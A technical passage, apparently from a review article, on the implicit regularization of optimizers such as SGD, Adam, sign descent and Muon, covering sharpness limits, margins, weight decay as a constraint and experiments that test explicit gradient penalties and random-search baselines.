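1. At zero loss, label noise gives the gradient of weight j a variance proportional to Hⱼⱼ. Adam's v approaches this variance, so its step size for weight j is proportional to 1/√Hⱼⱼ.
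2. SGD with a separate fixed step size ηⱼ for each weight would drift towards a smaller ΣηⱼHⱼⱼ. Rescaling the weights reduces this case to ordinary SGD.
3. Substituting Adam's step sizes, the drift follows −Σ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ, which is −2∇Σ√Hⱼⱼ.

In the diagonal linear network, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², this makes Adam favour sparse weights more strongly. With x = (1, 2) and target 5, the smallest value of Adam's measure for given weights is 2√|w₁| + 4√|w₂|. The trace falls steadily along the line of exact fits from (0, 2.5) to (5, 0). Adam's measure instead rises from 6.3 at (0, 2.5) to 7.7 at (5/3, 5/3) and is 4.5 at (5, 0), so both sparse fits are local minima along that line.

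Li and colleagues found that Adam recovered sparse weights from fewer examples than SGD but did no better in deep matrix factorization, probably because a small Σ√Hⱼⱼ does not favour low rank. They extend the analysis to other optimizers, including RMSProp and Shampoo. The analysis requires a training loss near its minimum, a set of connected minimizers and small steps. Language models do not come close to zero loss in pretraining, because the same text can continue in many ways.

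The result is consistent with the preference for large gradients in full-batch training. The correction behind that preference acts while the loss is falling and vanishes at an exact fit, whereas the effect here depends on noise that persists after the model fits the data.

### At the stability limit

Full-batch training with momentum or Adam also reaches an edge of stability. For momentum, the sharpness limit is 2(1 + β)/η, which is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the limit 2/η′ for plain gradient descent at the same effective step size η′. Momentum strengthens the gradient-norm penalty by the same factor. At β = 0.9, momentum therefore penalizes large gradients 19 times as much as plain gradient descent early in training, but allows sharpness to rise 19 times as high later. Which effect matters more depends on how much of training takes place at the limit.

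For Adam, the limit applies to the Hessian after dividing by each weight's current √v. The largest eigenvalue of this rescaled matrix can be at most 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. Since v depends on recent gradients, Adam can reach its limit even on a quadratic such as ½Sw², where the curvature S is constant. As training approaches the minimum, the gradient and v shrink, so the steps become too long for the curvature. With RMSProp and ε = 0, the weight can end up alternating between +η/2 and −η/2, whatever S is, and the rescaled curvature there is exactly 2/η.

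An oscillation can therefore restore stability in two ways, by moving the weights to a flatter region or by raising v. Regis and Chewi include both in their central flow for Adam, which has one equation each for the weights, m and v. The equation for the weights contains the same sharpness-reducing force as the central flow of gradient descent. In the equation for v, the oscillation adds diag(HΣH), where Σ is the covariance of the oscillation. As before, the requirement that the rescaled curvature stay at or below its limit determines Σ.

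Gradient descent's sharpness limit amounts to a penalty R(w), but Adam's does not, because the same weights can be stable with one value of v, the running average of squared gradients, and unstable with another. A penalty for Adam would have to depend on the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

Regis and Chewi also derived a central flow for AdamW. They compared it with full-batch training of a fully connected network at η = 10⁻⁵. The flow held the rescaled sharpness at the correct value and followed the weights more closely than a flow without the oscillation term. They did not derive a mini-batch version.

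### Margins on separable data

In classification with separable data, the direction of the weights depends on how the optimizer measures the length of a step. Gradient descent takes the steepest step of a given Euclidean length. Sign gradient descent takes the steepest step when length means the largest change in any weight, and Muon does when length means the largest singular value of the step. The same argument covers all three methods for full batches, tiny steps of constant length and no averaging over past gradients. Let ‖w‖ be the chosen norm, mᵢ the margin of example i as before, S = Σᵢe^(−mᵢ) the loss, and γ the largest value that the smallest mᵢ can take when ‖w‖ = 1.

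1. Moving at speed 1 along the weights that attain γ would lower S at a rate of at least γS. The steepest direction does at least as well, so ln(1/S) grows at a rate of at least γ.
2. No term e^(−mᵢ) exceeds S, so the smallest mᵢ is at least ln(1/S), and hence at least γt minus a constant.
3. In time t, ‖w‖ grows by at most t. The smallest mᵢ divided by ‖w‖ therefore approaches γ, the maximum.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues extended the margin result to steepest descent in general norms in their 2018 paper on optimization geometry. For one input x = (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 2), and sign steps approach (1, 1). Muon approaches the same direction as gradient descent when a classifier has a single output, because its weights form a vector, whose only singular value is its length. With several outputs, Muon maximizes the margin relative to the largest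 singular value of the weight matrix, which does not penalize spreading the weights over many singular directions.

Adam behaves like sign descent only while its gradients are much larger than ε. On separable data the gradients shrink to zero, so a positive ε eventually dominates and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Li and colleagues note that an earlier proof that Adam shares SGD's implied penalty relies on this late phase, which real training typically does not reach. For the input (1, 2), a gradient of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a loss of about 10⁻⁸.

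### Weight decay as a constraint

Under gradient descent, weight decay is the same as a ridge penalty. If Adam's step is close to the sign of the gradient, one step of AdamW is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ·(−sign(∇L)/λ).

Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way to a corner of the box where every |wⱼ| is at most 1/λ. It is the corner where the linear approximation to the loss is lowest. This is the Frank–Wolfe method for minimizing L inside the box. When the weights come to rest, each weight strictly inside the box has zero gradient, and every other weight is at a wall, with gradient descent pushing it outward. Cattaneo and Shigida credit proofs of this constrained interpretation to Xie and Li (2024) for AdamW and to Chen and colleagues (2024) for Lion. The same algebra applies to Muon with UVᵀ in place of the sign, and the constraint then limits the largest singular value of each weight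 matrix to 1/λ.

In the example with x = (1, 2) and target 5, λ = 1 confines the weights to the box |wⱼ| ≤ 1, so training ends at (1, 1), which predicts 3. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 gives (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17. With λ = 0.5, the box contains multiple exact fits, and the constraint does not determine which one training reaches. Sign steps starting from zero settle near (5/3, 5/3).

When gradients are noisy, weights can settle far inside the box. Unrolling the update shows that the weights are the average of m/√v over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, with the sign reversed, divided by λ. In the Llama experiment λ was 0.1, so the box limits each weight to between −10 and 10. If the noise in a weight's gradient is 50 times larger than its mean, m/√v averages only about 0.02, and the weight settles near 0.2.

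More generally, when noise dominates, v is close to the variance of the gradient. The average step for weight j is then about the mean gradient divided by τⱼ, the standard deviation of the noise. Setting this step equal to −λwⱼ gives the stationary point of L + ½Σλτⱼwⱼ², so AdamW's weight decay again acts like a ridge penalty, but a stronger one for weights with noisier gradients. The strengths τⱼ change during training and with the batch size, so the penalty can't be specified in advance.

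## Testing the penalties: adding them by hand and removing the optimizer

If large steps improve test accuracy because they implicitly penalize large gradients, adding the same penalty to the loss and training with small steps should bring the same improvement. Several groups have tried this on image classifiers, and one has estimated penalties directly from trained networks. A more drastic test removes the optimizer and draws random weights until some fit the training data.

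### Adding the gradient penalty at a small step size

The penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled mini-batches is η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. To test it, they replaced η in this term with an adjustable strength τ. On each batch, SGD then takes a step on

L_B(w) + (τ/4)‖∇L_B(w)‖²,

where L_B is the loss on that batch. At τ = η the added term has the same size as the one that SGD already implies. With the step size fixed at a small 2⁻⁹, they could vary the penalty alone.

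They trained a ten-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. To stay close to the theory, they used no momentum, step-size decay or batch normalization (which rescales activations using the other images in the batch), but they kept weight decay and data augmentation. They chose a small network because differentiating the penalty typically makes training take five to ten times as much computation.

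Test accuracy rose with τ, peaked at τ = 2⁻⁶ and then fell. Ordinary SGD without the added term also reached its best test accuracy at a step size of 2⁻⁶. The theory predicts this match, although its derivation assumes much smaller steps than these.

The penalty also removed much of the benefit of large steps. Without it, the step size with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy. With the penalty at τ = 2⁻⁶, a step size of 2⁻⁸ was best for both. In another experiment with η = 2⁻⁹, different batch sizes gave similar test accuracies as long as τ/B stayed constant, as one would expect if the gradient-variance part of the penalty matters most.

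Smith and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy that each run reached at any point, which somewhat inflates the results for every setting. They also warn that runs with small steps may not have converged even after 6,400 epochs. Slow convergence might explain part of the advantage of large steps, but it is unlikely to explain the gain from the penalty, because the penalized and unpenalized runs used the same small step size.

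Barrett and Dherin added the full-batch version, a multiple of ‖∇L‖², to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and report that test accuracy rose by more than 12%. They treat this as a control, because their claim that the implicit term helps would have been in doubt if the explicit one had not. The explicit term can be made as strong as desired, whereas the implicit one can grow only until the step size makes training unstable.

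In their two-weight model abx, very strong explicit penalties led to exact fits with small weight norms, though not necessarily the smallest. Starting from (2.8, 3.5), gradient flow with a penalty that dominates the loss ends at a² + b² ≈ 2.9, compared with 4.57 for plain gradient flow and 1.2 for the exact fit with the smallest norm.

### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked whether explicit terms could fully replace mini-batch noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the full data set at every step, and changed the procedure one stage at a time until the network's accuracy matched that of a well-tuned SGD baseline. All the runs in this table used random crops and flips.

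| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs, slower schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Clipping, doubled step size, penalty over blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Clipping, doubled step size, penalty over blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

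Without the penalty, longer training closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, and clipping, which shortens any full-data gradient longer than 0.25, closed another 6.5. The training loss was then about the same as SGD's, but the test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. Adding the penalty closed this remaining difference, which is the part of the gap that implicit regularization has to explain.

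Geiping and colleagues used Smith and colleagues' penalty with τ equal to the step size. They computed it over blocks of images that they never reshuffled, so it penalized differences between the blocks' gradients without adding noise. To avoid second derivatives, they approximated the penalty's gradient from the difference between the loss gradients at two nearby points.

The larger step size helped only in combination with the penalty. Doubling the step size without the penalty lowered the accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%. Adding the penalty at the original step size raised it to 94.70% with blocks of 128 and 94.97% with blocks of 32. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD gave 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. Geiping and colleagues conclude from this that the penalty provides a benefit SGD already has.

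Random augmentation still added noise to these runs, so the paper also reports training on a fixed data set of ten augmented copies of every image. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same data. Without clipping or the penalty, full-batch training reached 88.44%. On the original images without augmentation, full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD with newly tuned settings.

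The same recipe worked on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet without new tuning, and came within about half a percentage point of SGD on a VGG-16 after one adjustment. Simple artificial noise was a poor substitute for mini-batches. In the 300-step setting, additive noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

These results show that good accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require mini-batch noise. The penalized runs may still have ended at different solutions from SGD, since two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The penalty may also have worked in some way other than by keeping gradients small.

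### The penalty also lowers the sharpness limit

Cohen and colleagues point out a confounder in these experiments. Plain full-batch gradient descent holds the sharpness at or below 2/η, and adding a gradient penalty changes that limit. On the quadratic ½Sw², the penalty (τ/4)‖∇L‖² is (τ/4)S²w², so one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by

1 − ηS − ½ητS².

Training becomes unstable when this factor falls below −1, which happens when S exceeds

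(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ.

This value is always below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues tested the formula on a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. They used η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, as an experimenter might to imitate a step size of 0.04 while taking smaller steps. The formula gives a limit of 78, and the sharpness settled there instead of at 2/η = 200. With steps of size 0.04 the limit would be 50, so the explicit penalty reproduced most of the reduction in sharpness that the larger steps would have caused.

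The formula is for full-batch gradient descent without momentum and is only a rough guide to mini-batch training, but we can use it to estimate how large the effect could have been in Smith and colleagues' experiment.

| Step size η | Penalty strength τ | Sharpness limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁹ | none | 1,024 |
| 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻⁶ | 304 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 200 |
| 2⁻⁶ | none | 128 |

A penalty that would be modest under its exact gradient flow can therefore cut the sharpness limit by more than two thirds. Geiping and colleagues set τ equal to the step size, which lowers the limit by 38% in the same formula. Doubling the step size halved the limit again, which might be why the larger step size helped only after they added the penalty.

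Cohen and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty would bring little improvement if training closely followed the gradient flow of the penalized loss, with steps too small for oscillations to start. Their simulations support this indirectly, because the modified flow stayed close to ordinary gradient flow.

One could separate the two explanations by keeping τ fixed and reducing η further. At τ = 2⁻⁶, reducing η from 2⁻⁹ to 2⁻¹² would raise the sharpness limit from about 304 to about 960 and leave the penalty unchanged. The gradient norm would be the more likely cause if the gain in accuracy survived, and the sharpness limit if it disappeared.

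### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

In the substitution experiments, theory supplies the penalty. The gradient-matching method of Rudoler and colleagues instead estimates one from training itself, by choosing the coefficients Λ of a candidate penalty R(w; Λ) that minimize, at the trained weights,

‖∇R(w; Λ) + ∇L(w)‖².

For the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the best-fitting coefficient is λ = −w·∇L(w)/‖w‖². Their measure of fit is the share of the squared norm of the loss gradient that the penalty accounts for, which here equals the squared cosine of the angle between w and −∇L(w). A low value means that the remaining loss gradient is nearly perpendicular to the weights.

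They first checked the method on ReLU networks trained with known mixtures of an ℓ1 and a squared-length penalty. It recovered intermediate strengths accurately, but very weak penalties left too little signal. Very strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where their smoothed ℓ1 term is quadratic, so the fit could no longer separate the two penalties.

Rudoler and colleagues next tested early stopping in linear regression, where Ali and colleagues' formula gives the exact quadratic penalty. The test problem had 1,000 examples and 10 weights, and gradient descent stopped after 500 steps. A general quadratic penalty on 10 weights has 55 coefficients, but one trained model provides only 10 equations, one per weight. So they trained ten models on the same inputs with different true weights and stopped them all at the same step. This was enough to estimate the whole penalty matrix, and the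 estimate matched the formula.

Real data sets rarely come with ten independent sets of targets. Resampling a single data set with replacement worked less well, because each resampling changes the inputs and therefore the penalty. With 100 resampled models, the estimate was closer to the truth than a guess of zero only if the standard deviation of the noise in the targets was above about 6, twice that of the true weights.

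The version of the method that uses the training path passed a similar check. Rudoler and colleagues tested whether the estimated strength of the gradient-norm penalty agreed with Barrett and Dherin's coefficient for five-layer networks on MNIST. They compared each full-batch gradient descent step with an accurate simulation of gradient flow over the same time, because comparing it with −η∇L would give a difference of exactly zero. They describe the experiment as a calibration of the estimator, not as evidence that the penalty explains test accuracy.

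### Why a good fit does not identify the penalty

In the early-stopping experiment, Rudoler and colleagues also used a single trained model to fit a simpler penalty that treats each weight separately. The penalty's 10 coefficients differed from the true matrix, but when they minimized the loss with this penalty and without early stopping, they got exactly the original weights.

The two-weight example shows how this can happen. At t = 0.2, when the model predicts 3.16, ridge with λ ≈ 2.9 matches the loss gradient perfectly, but so does the weighted ℓ1 penalty

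1.84|w₁| + 3.68|w₂|.

Both fits explain 100% of the squared gradient, but minimizing the penalized loss need not return the original weights. With the ℓ1 penalty, for example, all nonnegative weights that predict 3.16 are minimizers. Rudoler and colleagues prove that retraining returns the original weights if the penalized loss is convex and curves upwards in every direction at the trained weights. Without convexity, the guarantee applies only near those weights.

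A second data set distinguishes the candidate penalties. If the target is 10 instead of 5 and training again stops at t = 0.2, the stopped weights double and predict 6.32. Ridge with the same λ also predicts 6.32, but the ℓ1 penalty predicts 8.16. A penalty that matches one trained model may therefore fail to match others, so evidence for a general preference has to come from new targets, new inputs or new starting weights.

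Dropout gave a less favourable result. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU networks of varying width, depth and dropout rate on MNIST and fitted a ridge penalty to each. In narrow networks the fitted strength rose sharply at high dropout rates, as one might expect, but in wider networks it was mostly smaller and sometimes fell as dropout increased. In all the networks, the penalty explained only a small part of the squared gradient.

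They then retrained ten of the networks that had been trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, starting from the same initial weights but replacing dropout with the fitted ridge penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.86% without it and 97.85% with the ridge penalty, so the penalty gave none of dropout's improvement. The retrained networks also classified about 1.7% of the test images differently from the dropout networks, although all of them classified every training image correctly.

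The fitted strengths were only about 10⁻⁹. The networks had nearly finished fitting the training data, so hardly any loss gradient remained for a penalty to match. The strengths also fell substantially during training, and a network whose weights are still changing has a nonzero gradient for reasons unrelated to regularization. Both problems affect any estimate that uses final weights alone. For dropout, Rudoler and colleagues conclude that a single ridge strength describes one part of a more complex effect that depends on the data.

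### Does lower sharpness mean better predictions?

The experiments on step size leave open whether reducing the sharpness is itself useful. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that networks computing the same function can have different sharpness. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no predictions. The model abx allows the same rescaling. With x = 1 and ab = 0.6, the sharpness is 1.2 when a and b are equal and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.06. Both settings have the same test error, so sharpness alone cannot distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

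The sharpness limit still matters despite this objection, because it can exclude whole functions as well as some of the rescaled weights that represent them. In the model abx, the smallest sharpness at which the weights can represent a slope k = ab is 2|k|x². If training must end with a sharpness of at most 2/η, it cannot settle at a slope larger in magnitude than 1/(ηx²), however it divides k between the two weights.

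One test that rescaling doesn't affect is to multiply each weight by its own random factor close to 1, because the same factors change the predictions of a network and its rescaled copy identically. Barrett and Dherin perturbed trained MNIST networks this way and found that those trained with larger steps kept more of their accuracy. As in their other comparisons, the step size may have changed more than one property of the networks.

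The evidence from comparing many networks is mixed. Geiping and colleagues cite Keskar and colleagues, who found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse predictions, and Jiang and colleagues, who found that measures of flatness were the most promising predictors of generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found only weak correlations between sharpness and generalization. Peleg and Hein (2024) cite that result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* when they call the relevance of sharpness unclear.

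A weak overall correlation is not surprising if flat solutions suit some problems and not others. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a trade-off between gradient descent's bias toward weights with a small norm and its bias toward weights with low sharpness. The diagonal linear network shows the conflict. With x = (1, 2) and target 5, gradient flow from small weights approaches w = (0, 2.5). Because there is only one training example, the sharpness at an exact fit equals the Hessian trace. Its smallest value for a given w is therefore again 4|w₁| + 16|w₂|, which is 40 at (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0).

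With η = 1/15, the sharpness limit is 30 and training cannot settle at (0, 2.5). Among the exact fits within the limit, (2.5, 1.25) has the smallest sum, 3.75, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5). The large step size makes predictions on new inputs worse if the true weights are (0, 2.5) and better if they are (5, 0). The training example is the same in both cases, so neither the sharpness nor the norm is enough to determine which solution will predict well.

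Normalization layers, which rescale activations, make the conflict more direct. If multiplying the weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged, the Hessian is divided by c². Doubling the weights then cuts the sharpness to a quarter, and weight decay raises the sharpness by shrinking the weights. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* notes that this follows the same pattern as its main result, although the training dynamics are different.

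### Networks found by random search

Geiping and colleagues removed the noise but kept gradient descent, whereas Chiang and colleagues (2023) removed both. Their procedure, *Guess and Check*, redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They compared these networks with SGD-trained networks that had a similar loss after normalizing for the size of the weights, and found similar test errors. They concluded that solutions that generalize well occupy more of the weight space than those that don't, an idea called the *volume hypothesis*, and that the optimizer's bias is secondary.

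Random search is feasible only for tiny data sets. A random labelling of 16 examples with two classes is correct with probability 1/65,536, and each additional example halves that probability. Peleg and Hein therefore repeated the comparison on small problems. In one, they obtained 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s.

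They found that the earlier result depended on SGD's initial weights, each of which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make a network's outputs large, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

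With this starting scale, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random search. With the standard smaller scale, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of random search hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change which class it predicts. Random search still did far better than guessing, so the architecture accounts for a good part of the result, but SGD with the smaller scale made fewer than a quarter as many errors.

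The comparison at equal loss was also misleading, because well-trained networks had much lower normalized losses than random ones and the two groups barely overlapped. To get an overlap, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one epoch. Even then, the SGD-trained networks were more accurate than random networks with the same normalized loss.

They then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD's accuracy and left random search's mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins. Making it deeper lowered the accuracy of both methods by similar amounts, which they attribute to the architecture, though they add that depth need not always hurt. These experiments used two-class problems with very few examples, and the relative importance of architecture and optimizer might be different with 50,000 images.

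*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), a theoretical study of matrix factorization, reaches a different conclusion about depth. It proves that random search generalizes worse as the factors become wider and better as their number grows. A simple argument makes both results plausible. In a wide factorization with independent random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms. This makes the entries nearly independent, so selecting products that fit the observed entries gives almost no information about the missing ones. Multiplying more random factors spreads the singular values apart and moves the product towards low rank, which helps if the true matrix has low rank.

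*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts that random networks can predict well but attributes this to how weights determine the function, not to the shape of the loss. Its experiments reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a squared loss in place of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Ordinary networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data often predicts well.

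Random search thus provides a baseline for measuring how much the optimizer adds to a network's performance. For Peleg and Hein's 16 images, the architecture raises accuracy from about 50% to 83%, and SGD with a good initialization raises it to 96%.

### Data seen only once

Most of these experiments reuse a small training set many times, so a model can fit the training data and still predict badly on new data. If every batch contains new examples, as is roughly the case when developers pretrain language models on very large text collections, two things change.

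The first change is that the penalty becomes (η/4)‖∇L‖², where L is now the expected loss on new data. The derivation for shuffled batches changes only where it averages the products Hⱼgᵢ of one batch's Hessian and an earlier batch's gradient. Fresh batches are independent, so each product averages to H∇L, and k steps contain k(k − 1)/2 of them. The average path then differs from gradient flow on L by −½kη²H∇L, which is the effect of this penalty.

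This is the penalty of full-batch gradient descent. It lacks the gradient-variance term that Smith and colleagues derived, because that term comes from reusing a fixed set of batches in shuffled order. Mini-batch noise can still cause a slow drift towards lower curvature over about 1/η² steps, but over fewer steps it has no average effect at this order.

The second change is more fundamental because when the training loss and the test loss are the same quantity, there is no overfitting for a penalty to prevent. The penalty can only move the minimum away from the weights with the lowest test loss. Implicit regularization could still help by making the loss fall faster. Vyas and colleagues studied SGD on data seen only once and reported that the mini-batch noise seemed to help little.

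Large steps and adaptive optimizers may help by speeding up training. Cohen and colleagues argue that the oscillations of adaptive optimizers such as RMSProp steer training into regions of lower curvature, where the optimizer can take larger steps. In their account, the preference for low curvature is useful for speed, whether or not flatter solutions predict better. Their analysis covers full-batch training, so it does not show how large the effect is with fresh mini-batches.

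The optimizer's settings can change a language model's sharpness, as Adam's β₂ did in Cattaneo and Shigida's Llama experiment, but the argument above gives no reason to expect the flatter model to have a lower loss on new text. The case for implicit regularization is stronger in fine-tuning, where a developer may pass over a small data set several times and overfitting is again possible.

Rudoler and colleagues discuss what gradient matching would require for language models but have not applied it to them. The number of weights is not an obstacle in itself, because each weight adds an equation for estimating the same few coefficients. But developers combine several data sets, changing objectives, explicit penalties and many modifications of the optimizer, whose effects can depend on each other. To attribute a penalty to one component, a researcher would have to train with and without that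 component, and would need the training data, the objective and often the optimizer's state. Publicly released weights usually come without these.
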